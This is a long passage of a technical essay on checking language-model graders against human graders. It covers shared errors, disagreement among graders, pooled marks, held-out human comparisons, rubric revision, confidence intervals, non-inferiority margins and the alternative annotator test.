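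Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated four blood tests and a bacterial culture. In one scenario, the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people, while the culture's errors were independent. A model that assumed independence for all five tests underestimated how often the culture gave a correct negative result for uninfected people. Its 95% intervals for that figure contained the true value in only 8% of simulations, compared with 97% when the model allowed for the dependence.

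The likely reason is that the model treated people missed by all four blood tests as healthy, so it counted the culture's correct positive results for them as false alarms. Evaluators could misjudge an automated grader in the same way when they compare it with several people who trained together.

Assuming independence was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. When Keddie and colleagues treated the culture as perfect, their estimates of how often the blood tests cleared healthy people were 10 to 20 percentage points too low, and the 95% intervals never contained the true value. By the same reasoning, taking the first grader's marks as correct can be worse than using a flawed model that allows for that grader's mistakes.

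An evaluator can add dependence to the model, but has to decide which graders share errors and on which answers. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed test results from 320 hospital patients in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection. They estimated that the culture test detected 60% to 74% of infected patients, depending on the form of dependence they assumed.

Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found substantial improvements over independence models when they specified which tests were dependent. When they allowed for dependence between any pair of tests, the model worked reasonably well only if the dependence was confined to either diseased or healthy people. They note that common statistical checks are unreliable for identifying dependent tests. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence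 assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says that researchers should ideally decide beforehand which tests are dependent, based on how the tests work. For graders, that means knowing who trained together, who helped write the rubric and whose marks the developers used for tuning.

### Shared errors among language models

Adding language models to make up the numbers is tempting because they cost much less than a third person. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how much independent evidence they provide by having them choose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. They estimated the equivalent number of independent judges as

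number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

which is 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. This figure describes the precision of the judges' average error rate and doesn't mean that three or four judges could replace the panel.

More accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91–93% of the pairs, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies didn't remove the correlation, and neither did controlling for how difficult the small models had found each pair, so the leading models seem to share blind spots that the small models don't have.

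Running the same model again is an even poorer substitute for a third grader. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that repeated runs made a model's essay scores more consistent but not more valid. The models were still less accurate than a second trained human on three of four sets of English essays and on essays from a Brazilian national exam.

Methods that weight the judges have had limited success. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Dawid and Skene's method was slightly more accurate than a simple majority vote on one dataset, no different on another and slightly less accurate on two. On 51 items all nine judges were wrong, so no weighting of their votes could have recovered the right answer.

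Ignoring dependence between judges can also produce confident mistakes about single items. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct an example with three judges whose individual error rates are known exactly. A method that assumes independence still gives the wrong label with near certainty, because it treats repeated evidence as new. Their method models how pairs of judges vote together, and beat the older methods on three real tasks with six language models.

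*CARE* (2026) tries to separate an answer's true quality from other influences that affect several judges at once, such as a shared bias. One version assumes that the dominant pattern in the scores represents quality. This is reasonable if the judges' scores agree mainly because they judge well, but a strong enough shared bias could be the dominant pattern. *AGORA* (2026) identifies a separate problem with Dawid and Skene's method, which sorts answers into a fixed number of quality levels. If quality is continuous, as it probably is for essays, the model is wrong even when the judges' errors are independent.

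When a program and a human grader disagree, it can also be unclear which one is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested language models and another kind of automated judge, and found that they agreed with one another more than with human labels. The judges may have applied the rubric too literally, or the people may have followed conventions that the rubric didn't mention. The paper lists several possible causes and says that its data can't distinguish between them. If the people were applying an unwritten rule, a teacher who knew only the rubric might well agree with the programs.

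A grader can share errors with an answer's author too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to judge other models' answers to questions with known solutions. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted their wrong answers when they matched its own.

### Evidence from outside the marks

Finding a mistake that every grader makes requires information beyond their marks. A panel of experts can supply it if they know something the graders don't. For the Market Street essays, the rubric's author could say whether an objection needs a reasoned reply.

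Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel of a fixed size will always give a program the same score as the true answers would. They also show that a larger panel can do worse than a smaller one. Scoring two programs against one person can rank them correctly while scoring them against the majority vote of three people reverses the order.

A third person who grades disputed items can also catch errors the other two graders share, if the batch includes enough items on which they agreed. *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of misinformation and language models, gave a third annotator ten replies on which the first annotator and an automated grader had disagreed, mixed with ten on which the two human annotators had agreed. Ten agreed items are too few to reliably find an uncommon shared error. If two graders were both wrong on 5% of the items they agreed on, a random ten of those items would include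 at least one error only 40% of the time. A 95% chance would require about 60 items, and the third person would still have to recognise the mistake.

An evaluator can create a small answer key by planting errors in sound proofs, such as a division by zero, and checking whether the graders notice them. This measures shared error directly. If two graders each miss 10 of 40 planted errors and their misses are independent, they should have 2 or 3 misses in common. If they have 8 in common, they share a blind spot. Including the original proofs would also show whether the graders report errors that aren't there. The main weakness is that planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and the evaluator can plant only the kinds of error they think of.

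Sometimes later events reveal the right answer. Resnick and colleagues give as examples a biopsy that confirms a tumour, an event that settles a forecast and an investigation that confirms fraud. A later replication might show whether a research report's main finding was right. Such evidence usually arrives late and covers only some cases. For example, doctors are more likely to take a biopsy when a scan looks suspicious, so they may never discover the tumours that everyone who read the scans missed. Most essays have no later outcome that would show what mark they should have received.

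Evaluators can use a small set of trusted marks to correct a program's results on a larger set. A program's mistakes shrink the differences it measures between models, but an evaluator who knows the program's error rates on valid and invalid answers can calculate the true pass rates from the measured ones. Jain and colleagues used human annotations of feedback from five models to reduce the largest error in their estimates to 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule.

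The correction works only if the error rates also apply to the new answers. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends correcting results only where the trusted sample covers the kind of work under test, and otherwise reporting a range of possible values. The trusted marks must also be right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds confidence intervals to this kind of correction, but it treats the human marks as true and leaves disagreement between people to future work. If everyone who supplied the trusted marks misread the rubric, the correction will move the program's pass rate closer to theirs and further from the true one.

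## Answers on which human graders disagree

The two people who marked the Market Street essay disagreed about the objection because the rubric's wording allowed either mark. Graders also disagree when one of them overlooks something, or when a right mark exists but is hard to determine. These causes need different remedies, and an agreement rate doesn't show which of them led to a disagreement.

### Slips, hard cases and open rubrics

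A slip is a mistake that the grader would correct on a second look. Suppose a rubric item for a research report is "cites at least three sources". One grader counts three, but the other misses a source in a footnote and counts two. Anyone who recounts will find three.

A hard case has a correct mark, but a careful grader can still miss it. Suppose the item is "every step is valid", and a proof swaps the order of two infinite sums, which is legitimate only under certain conditions. One grader notices that the conditions don't hold, while another who worked just as carefully misses this.

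An open rubric permits more than one mark, as the wording of "answers an objection" does for the Market Street essay.

An evaluator can often find out why two human graders disagree on an answer by having both mark it again after a few weeks, without seeing any earlier marks, and then explain their marks to each other.

| Cause | When both mark the answer again | When they explain their marks |
|---|---|---|
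| Slip | the grader who slipped usually corrects it | one concedes at once |
| Hard case | the same grader may well miss the error again | one concedes after following the argument |
| Open rubric | both tend to repeat their marks | both marks remain defensible |

These signs aren't conclusive, because a grader who can see both readings of an open item may switch between them from one week to the next, which looks like a slip. The direction of the disagreements can help. If two equally careful graders disagree on 12 essays and the same one gives the fail every time, they are probably applying different standards. If the disagreements were random slips, one grader would give all 12 fails in only about 1 in 2,000 such sets.

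Discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes how three experts scored 1,600 computer-written news summaries in two rounds. In the second round, each expert could see the others' first scores, and Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The experts may have corrected slips, learned from one another or deferred to the others, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Evaluators should ask graders to record why they changed a mark, for example "I missed this" or "both marks are defensible".

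### What a pooled mark hides

Many evaluators pool several people's marks by taking the mean, the median or a majority vote. Pooling works well for slips, because two graders seldom slip on the same item. For a hard case, it works only if most of the graders find the right mark. If only one of three graders spots an error in a proof, the majority mark will be wrong.

The rubric for an open-ended item permits several marks for the same answer, but pooling the graders' marks produces only one. If three graders give an essay 1, 3 and 5 out of 5, the median is 3. A program that gives it 5 will look badly wrong, although a qualified grader gave the same mark.

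A pooled mark also depends on who the graders were. Five crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, had scored the same 1,600 summaries as the experts. Narayanan compared one language model's scores with each group's average. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, depending on the quality scored, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Between the smallest and largest models in the same family, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the average correlation with the crowdworkers stayed close to zero.

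Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't scoring at random. But their scores depended partly on the news article and hardly at all on which of 16 systems had summarised it, so they were nearly useless for comparing the systems. Both groups' averages were reliable enough that either would have passed a reliability check.

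### Comparing the program with a held-out human

Because a pooled mark is easier to agree with than one person's, it is unfair to the humans to score a program against the pool while scoring them against one another. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured how much this matters in three software datasets:

- 1,163 summaries of computer code in Java and Python, each with scores from three people for adequacy, conciseness and fluency
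- 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code, with scores from six people for how well they explained what had changed and why
- 124 pieces of Java code, with scores from nine students for readability

For each dataset, they took the model that had agreed most closely with people in the original study: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. They measured its agreement with the median human score. For a fair comparison, they measured each person's agreement with the median of the other people's scores. They also tested three newer models in the same way. All figures in the table are Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scores.

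| Quality scored | Humans with one another | Held-out human | Original program | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, Java | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Adequacy, Python | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
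| Fluency, Java | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit messages: what | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

On readability, a held-out human scores 0.40 and Mistral Large scores 0.28. This fair comparison removes Mistral Large's apparent lead of 0.28 to 0.23 over the humans, but it doesn't prove that people are better, because the difference between 0.28 and 0.40 is not statistically significant. The true-score model predicts the held-out human's score almost exactly. If one grader has a reliability of 0.23, the average of eight has a reliability of 0.71, and a ninth grader should correlate with that average at √(0.23 × 0.71) = 0.40.

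GPT-4's lead on the question of why a change was made disappears in the same way. None of the original programs beat the held-out human in any row. He and colleagues also avoided pooling by treating the program as one more grader and averaging its agreement with each person. Humans agreed with one another more than with the program in all nine comparisons, and only the readability difference could easily have been due to chance.

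The newer models did not consistently agree with the human scores more than the original programs did. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed more in four of the nine rows, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each did so in two. This comparison favours the older programs, because the original studies had picked them for their agreement with these same human scores, and He and colleagues reused the original prompts. Alpha also falls if a model is stricter or more lenient than the graders. The table therefore doesn't show whether the newer models understood the code better.

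He and colleagues also tested two systems that combine several verdicts from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. One of them, CodeVisionary, reached 0.52 on readability. When the researchers scored it and the held-out human against the same eight people, it beat the human by 0.16, a statistically significant difference. But it reached only 0.37 on why a change was made, where a held-out human reached 0.78. An evaluator who tested it on only one of these tasks could have concluded either that it can replace a person or that it can't, depending on the task.

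### Why programs seem to win on disputed answers

An overall agreement figure doesn't separate the answers human graders agree on from those they disagree on. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed grouping answers by how much the human graders agree and reporting results for each group separately. One of their datasets has about 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The table compares their labels with Claude 3 Sonnet's, using Krippendorff's alpha.

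| Human labels | Share of pairs | Humans with one another | Model with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model seems as good as a person, but when the pairs are grouped, it falls short on the clear ones and appears to make up for this on the disputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues warn that this success is an illusion, and show in a simulation that even a program that labels at random can seem to beat people when enough items are disputed. With binary items, this happens because two people who disagree on an item have zero agreement on it, while a coin toss will match each of them half the time.

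He and colleagues showed that the same illusion can make one human grader look better than other human graders. On the code summaries to which all three people gave different adequacy scores, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.43 higher than the held-out human's in both Java and Python. The researchers then had one of the three people stand in for the program, and counted a summary as disputed if the other two disagreed about it. This person led the other two by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo led the same two people on the same summaries by only 0.26 and 0.30.

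Each of the three people's scores was substituted for the program's in turn, so the lead can't reflect greater skill. It arises because the evaluator chose summaries on which two of the people disagreed, which guarantees that those two will agree poorly. The evaluator didn't use the third person's scores to choose the summaries, and those scores will often fall between the other two people's.

Six people graded the commit messages, enough for a cleaner test. On the 200 messages where their scores differed most on how well the message explained why the change was made, GPT-4 reached 0.63, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.40. A held-out human reached 0.57, which shrank GPT-4's lead to 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then used three of the graders to identify the disputed messages and only the other three to score GPT-4 and the humans. Averaged over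 all 20 ways of dividing the six graders, GPT-4's lead was 0.03.

Sorting items by human agreement also distorts the results where graders agree most. When all the graders give the same mark, human agreement is 1.00 by definition, so a program can only equal it or fall short. He and colleagues checked this by having only the remaining graders, not the held-out person, determine which messages were unanimous. The held-out person's agreement on these messages then fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for what had changed and to 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly worse than that person. On readability, however, Mistral Large's shortfall in the group with the most agreement dropped from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant. The gap of 0.17 that Elangovan and colleagues found on unanimous sentence pairs is probably too large for the same reason.

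Evaluators who sort answers by disagreement should use one group of graders to sort them and another to provide the human benchmark. Ordinary double grading has too few people for this. If the same two graders do both, the program's lead on the disputed answers is very little evidence that it grades better than people.

### One score that discounts disputed answers

Groups of answers are awkward to use when ranking many programs, so He and colleagues propose a single score called human-ceiling agreement. It is 0 for a program no closer to people than random marks are, and 1 for a program as close to people as they are to one another:

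human-ceiling agreement = total of weight × (random gap − program gap) ÷ total of weight × (random gap − human gap)

The human gap is the average distance, in points, between individual people's marks for an answer. The random gap is the average distance between those marks and random ones, which are drawn to match the overall frequencies of human marks. The answer's weight is the random gap minus the human gap, or zero if the result is negative.

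In the researchers' example, each mark from 1 to 5 is equally common. An answer with marks of 5, 5 and 5 gets a weight of 2, one with 4, 4 and 3 gets 0.67, and one with 1, 3 and 5 gets 0. A program that gives 4 to the first two answers scores 0.60, whatever mark it gives the third.

In the real data, when commit messages were graded on how well they explain why a change was made, the most disputed messages made up half the set but carried only 17% of the weight. Most programs scored below 1. On the conciseness of Java summaries, the three newer models scored between −0.32 and −0.42, which is worse than random marks would score. This can happen when a program is much stricter or more lenient than people, because the random marks are right on average.

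CodeVisionary scored 1.13 on readability, but people's marks there were only slightly closer to one another than random marks were. When human and random agreement are so close, a small difference in points becomes a large difference in the score. He and colleagues recommend publishing the score alongside the results for each group and keeping human review for disputed answers.

### When graders must choose one of several defensible marks

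Most marking forms require a grader to choose one mark, even if the grader thinks two are reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show that this can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong automated grader, because human and automated graders may choose differently between two reasonable marks.

Suppose 100 essays are graded on whether they answer an objection. The correct mark is clear for 60 of them. The other 40 dismiss an objection without giving a reason, so either mark is defensible, but teachers pass all 40 when they have to choose.

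| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct marks on the 60 clear essays | 60 | 50 |
| Mark for the 40 open essays | fail | pass |
| Agreement with the teachers' chosen marks | 60% | 90% |
| Marks the teachers would accept as reasonable | 100% | 90% |

Program B scores much higher on agreement, although it is the only one that gave any indefensible marks. To avoid this result, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking each grader for a "response set", meaning every mark the grader considers reasonable. Another solution is to add a "maybe" option for cases where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

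An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), tested the "maybe" option in simulations. One human rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a program as three ratings without it. Differences in how people and programs settled open cases often harmed the choice more than human mistakes did. Mistakes affect every program's comparison with people similarly, but a habit of settling open cases one way can favour a particular program.

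The earlier version also estimated the harm on real data, using people's ratings of whether online comments were toxic. The program that best matched the majority rating performed 34% worse than the best available program. This figure depends on an assumption, because the data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer and the researchers had to guess how many of the people who gave it would also have accepted "toxic".

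When the share was 20% or less, choosing the program that agreed most with the majority led to the best of the five, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there was no loss. At 30%, this method still led to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would have made the same decision as people on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small, a relative loss of about 34%. At 40%, the gap was wider, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 42% and Mistral Small at 100%. The published version of the paper covers nine models and 11 rating tasks and puts the largest loss at 31%, so an evaluator shouldn't expect to lose that much on every open rubric.

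Response sets also have weaknesses. A grader who selects every mark to avoid a decision gives the program credit for any mark, so the evaluator should report how many marks graders accepted on average. Pupils also care which defensible mark they get. If Program A replaced the teachers, 40 pupils would lose a point, which would matter to them even if the fail was reasonable. When marks have consequences, it is better to settle what the item means before using it.

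### Choosing what to score the program against

Resnick and colleagues base the choice of reference on whether each answer has a correct mark and whether an error does as much harm on a borderline answer as on an obvious one. For example, a missed tumour harms the patient equally however hard it was to see, but a hospital may face more blame for missing one that 90% of radiologists would have caught.

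| Is there a correct mark? | Do all errors do equal harm? | What to score the program against |
|---|---|---|
| No | either | one grader at a time |
| Yes | no, obvious errors are worse | one grader at a time, as a practical choice |
| Yes | yes, and correct marks are obtainable for a sample | the correct marks |
| Yes | yes, but correct marks are unobtainable | no method has a theoretical justification |

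Scoring against one grader at a time means measuring how often the program matches each person's marks, then averaging those rates. The average is an unbiased estimate of how often the program would match a grader picked at random. Adding graders makes the estimate more precise without changing what it measures.

Comparing a program with a majority vote instead of a single grader changes its agreement rate. Suppose 60% of graders would pass each essay in a set, and a program passes them all. The program agrees with a randomly chosen grader 60% of the time, with the majority of three graders 65% of the time, and with the majority of a very large panel almost every time, even though 40% of graders would still fail each essay.

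Pooling can reverse the ranking of two programs. Suppose 95% of graders would pass each of 40 clear essays and 55% would pass each of 60 borderline ones. Program C passes the clear essays and fails the borderline ones, while Program D does the opposite. Scored against one grader at a time, C gets 65% and D gets 35%. Scored against the majority of a large panel, C gets 40% and D gets 60%. Few schools would prefer D, since it fails essays that almost every teacher would pass.

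Reaching a consensus through discussion is most useful when there is a correct mark that most graders miss. If only one of three graders spots an invalid step in a proof, a program that also spots it will agree with one grader, while a program that misses it will agree with two. Scoring against the majority vote is even worse, since it gives full credit to the program that missed the error. Discussion can correct this because the grader who found the error can show it to the other two. All three should record their marks independently before the discussion, and they should also discuss some of the answers they agreed on.

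Resnick and colleagues believe that evaluators rarely face the situation in the table's last row. They argue that when the truth is unobservable, the question is usually a matter of opinion, and obvious errors usually do more harm than borderline ones. Marking proofs seems to be an exception. Whether a step is valid is not a matter of opinion, and a pupil who wrongly loses a point loses the same amount whether the grader's mistake was obvious or subtle. If an expert has time to work through a sample of the proofs in full, the evaluator can get marks that are close to correct and score the program against them.

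One rubric may need several references, because the answers to both questions can differ between items. For "cites at least three sources", a recount gives the correct mark. For "every step is valid", people who can follow the mathematics should adjudicate. For "answers an objection", unless someone rewrites the item, the automated grader should be scored against one human grader at a time, using graders who represent the people whose judgement matters.

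### Revising the rubric

Rewriting an open item can prevent disagreement, but not every change helps. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested several changes on school essays and on language models' responses to instructions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two graders rank every pair of answers the same way and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

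| Program and task | All criteria in one request | A separate request for each criterion | Separate requests, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, word choice in essays | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1, word choice in essays | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, following instructions | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1, following instructions | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Asking about each criterion in a separate request made the most difference on instruction-following, where the criteria were yes-or-no questions. When the programs answered all the questions at once, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues suspect that an early impression of an answer influences later judgements, as it can with people. Examples and context helped GPT-4o on essays, where the sample essays answered the same question as the essays it was marking. They did little for instruction-following,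 where the examples came from different tasks with different criteria.

Splitting a judgement into parts did not reliably help. On instruction-following, GPT-4o's single overall score had a tau of 0.54 with people's overall scores, higher than any of its results for separate criteria. One likely reason is that the researchers combined the criteria by taking the share of "yes" answers, which gives a trivial requirement the same weight as a vital one. On essays, splitting seemed to help when the original rubric was complicated, but less when it was simple.

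Huynh and colleagues gave the revised rubrics only to the programs and compared the results with existing human marks. Their study is therefore a good guide to instructing a program, but it can't show whether a clearer rubric would help people agree. The examples also included human scores, so GPT-4o may have learned from them how severe those graders were as well as what the criteria meant. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, where the clarifications used no human marks, agreement with people did not improve.

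Testing a revised rubric item requires both people and the program to mark new answers with it. Suppose the author of the Market Street rubric changes the item to "answers an objection with at least one reason". If the two people now agree more often but the program's agreement with them stays the same, the program is probably not following the new wording. If agreement doesn't improve either between the people or with the program, the wording was probably not the main problem, and the evaluator should look for slips and hard cases.

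Evaluators can also raise agreement with human labels by deleting rubric items on which automated graders disagree, as the CalibratedRubric method described in *Agreement Without Alignment* does. But deleting an item changes what the total mark rewards. If a school dropped "answers an objection" because graders disagreed about it, pupils would no longer get any credit for dealing with the other side of an argument.

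## How many answers to double-grade, and tests for replacing a human

An agreement rate describes only the answers that the graders happened to mark. Another sample would give a slightly different rate, so a gap between two rates may be due to luck. For an agreement rate *p* measured on *n* independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The two reviewers in *BLUEX v2* agreed on 94.5% of 200 judgements, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the judgements are independent. Au and Noronha's two human graders agreed on 70% of 30 responses, which gives a margin of about 16 points, so their true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 86%.

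The formula fails on small samples and on rates close to 100%. If two graders agreed on 30 items out of 30, it would give a margin of zero, even though 30 items can't prove that they always agree. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using such formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), on samples of fewer than a few hundred. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, would run from 89% to 100% here.

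A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which answers were selected. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a benchmark of clinical questions, reports a Wilson interval of 85.6% to 96.9% for its automated grader's agreement with experts, and notes that this agreement is higher than the 81% between humans on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. But the two figures come from different tasks, and the interval doesn't measure how often two experts would have agreed on the clinical answers.

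### Several items from one answer

The 200 judgements in *BLUEX v2* came from only 55 answers, or about 3.6 judgements per answer. A reviewer who misreads an answer may mark several of its items wrongly, so disagreements tend to cluster in the same answers. The number of independent items that would carry as much information is

items ÷ (1 + (items per answer − 1) × correlation within answers)

The correlation measures how much more similar grader agreement is for two items from the same answer than for two items from different answers. If it were 0.3, the 200 judgements would give as much information as about 112 independent ones, and the margin would grow from 3.2 points to 4.2.

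Grading more answers helps much more than adding rubric items. If items on the same answer have a correlation of 0.3, one answer can never count as more than 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.3 independent items, however many items the graders mark.

Answers can also cluster by question. The 55 answers were five models' responses to the same 11 questions. If the judgements on each question had a correlation of only 0.1, 200 judgements would be equivalent to about 74 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, cites a finding from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that allowing for clustering can more than triple the standard error, which is equivalent to losing more than eight-ninths of the sample.

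Accounting for clustering doesn't always change the conclusion. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how sensitive automated graders are to the wording of their instructions, drew 250 of its items from 50 search topics, and its conclusions held when the researchers adjusted for this. They also found that their script didn't account for the shared sources in two of the four tasks, so intervals labelled as clustered by source were actually clustered by item.

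### Comparing both rates on the same resamples

An evaluator who wants to know whether the program agrees with the first grader as often as the second grader does needs an interval for the difference between the two rates. The bootstrap provides one for any agreement statistic, including kappa:

1. Draw as many answers as the sample contains, at random and with replacement, so that some answers appear twice and others not at all. Each answer brings all of its rubric items with it.
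2. Calculate human–human and machine–human agreement on this resample, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Resampling whole answers accounts for clustering within them. The evaluator should compute both rates on the same resample because a resample with many hard answers tends to lower both, and subtracting one rate from the other removes much of that effect. If several answers share a question, as in *BLUEX v2*, the evaluator should resample whole questions, although 11 questions are too few for a reliable interval.

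The published agreement rates for *BLUEX v2* allow a rough calculation without the individual marks. Of 200 judgements, the second reviewer alone matched the first on 18, and the program alone did on 8. The difference is (18 − 8) ÷ 200, or 5 percentage points, with an interval of about 0 to 10 points if the judgements are independent. With a within-answer correlation of 0.3, the interval is about −2 to 12 points, so this comparison alone can't rule out that the program is as good as the second reviewer.

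The evaluator can get more information from the same marks by using each human as the reference in turn and averaging the program's two agreement rates. This average is 6.25 points below the human–human agreement rate, with an interval of about 0.4 to 12 points after the same allowance for clustering. This is fair evidence that the program agrees with a human grader less often than another human does, but the size of the shortfall is very uncertain.

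Very small samples can give intervals too wide to be useful. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared agreement among human examiners on Thai bar-exam essays with agreement among language models. It recalculated Krippendorff's alpha for both groups on the same 5,000 resamples of 15 cases. The models' alpha was higher in 98.5% of the resamples, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.03 to 0.76. Three contested cases accounted for most of the gap. Without them, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

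### "No significant difference" and non-inferiority

Suppose a second grader agrees with the first on 27 of 30 items and a program agrees with the first on 24. Only the second grader matches the first on 5 items, and only the program does on 2. A standard test of whether this split could be due to chance gives a p-value of 0.45, so the evaluator could truthfully report no significant difference between the program and a human. But the confidence interval for the program's shortfall runs from about −7 to 27 points, so the program could be slightly better than the second grader or far worse. The difference was not significant mainly because the sample was small.

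To show that the program is good enough, the evaluator has to set in advance the largest shortfall they would accept, called the margin. The program is non-inferior if the whole interval for its shortfall lies below that margin. The table applies a 5-point margin to three invented results.

| Items | Second grader's agreement | Program's agreement | Shortfall (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
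|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 80% | 10 points (−7 to 27) | no | not shown |
| 1,000 | 90% | 88% | 2 points (−0.3 to 4.3) | no | yes |
| 2,000 | 90% | 88% | 2 points (0.4 to 3.6) | yes | yes |

In the last row, the program is significantly worse than the second grader and still good enough by the evaluator's own standard.

The margin should depend on what the marks are for, and it should be set before anyone sees the results. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which presents a system for writing literature surveys, described its automated grader as close to human experts. The grader's average kappa with the experts was 0.646, while the experts' average kappa with one another was 0.696. A shortfall of 0.05 may well be acceptable, but readers can't tell from the word "close" how large a shortfall would have been too much. The study also showed that the grader did better than random marks, which is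 a far easier test. The ETS limit of 0.10 on a program's shortfall could serve as a margin if evaluators required the whole interval, not only the estimate, to lie below it.

The margin largely determines how many answers the graders need to mark. Let *D* be the share of items on which exactly one of the second grader and the program matches the first grader. If the program truly agrees as often as the second grader does, an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority requires about

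7.85 × *D* ÷ margin²

independent items. In *BLUEX v2*, *D* was 26 ÷ 200 = 0.13. The table uses this value, a within-answer correlation of 0.3 and 3.6 items per answer.

| Margin | Independent items | Items after allowing for clustering | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 180 | 50 |
| 5 points | 410 | 730 | 200 |
| 3 points | 1,130 | 2,030 | 560 |

If the program is truly a little worse than the second grader, but within the margin, the evaluator needs many more answers. For example, if the program is 2 points worse and the margin is 5, the true difference is only 3 points from the margin, so the evaluator would need about as many answers as for a margin of 3 with no true difference.

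### The alternative annotator test

These calculations treat the second grader as a fair sample of human graders, but one person may be unusually careful or careless. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that compares a program with several people in turn. They recommend at least three people, who all mark the same 50 to 100 items. It works as follows:

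1. Leave out one person.
2. For each item, measure how closely the program's mark matches the remaining people's marks, and how closely the left-out person's mark does. For categories this is the share of the others who gave the same mark, and for scores it depends on the distance from theirs.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the program is at least as close as the left-out person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the program. Ties count for both.
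4. Subtract a cost allowance from the person's share, because human marks are more expensive. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. The program wins against this person if its share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share.
6. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The program passes if it wins against at least half of them.

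Suppose three teachers and a program mark 100 essays, and the evaluator compares the program and one of the teachers against the other two. The program is closer to those two on 10 essays, the teacher is closer on 16, and they tie on 74. Counting ties for both, the program scores 84% and the teacher 90%. The allowance for experts lowers the program's threshold from 90% to 70%, which it exceeds easily (p = 0.004). The allowance for crowdworkers lowers the threshold only to 80%, and the program's score isn't significantly above that (p = 0.22).

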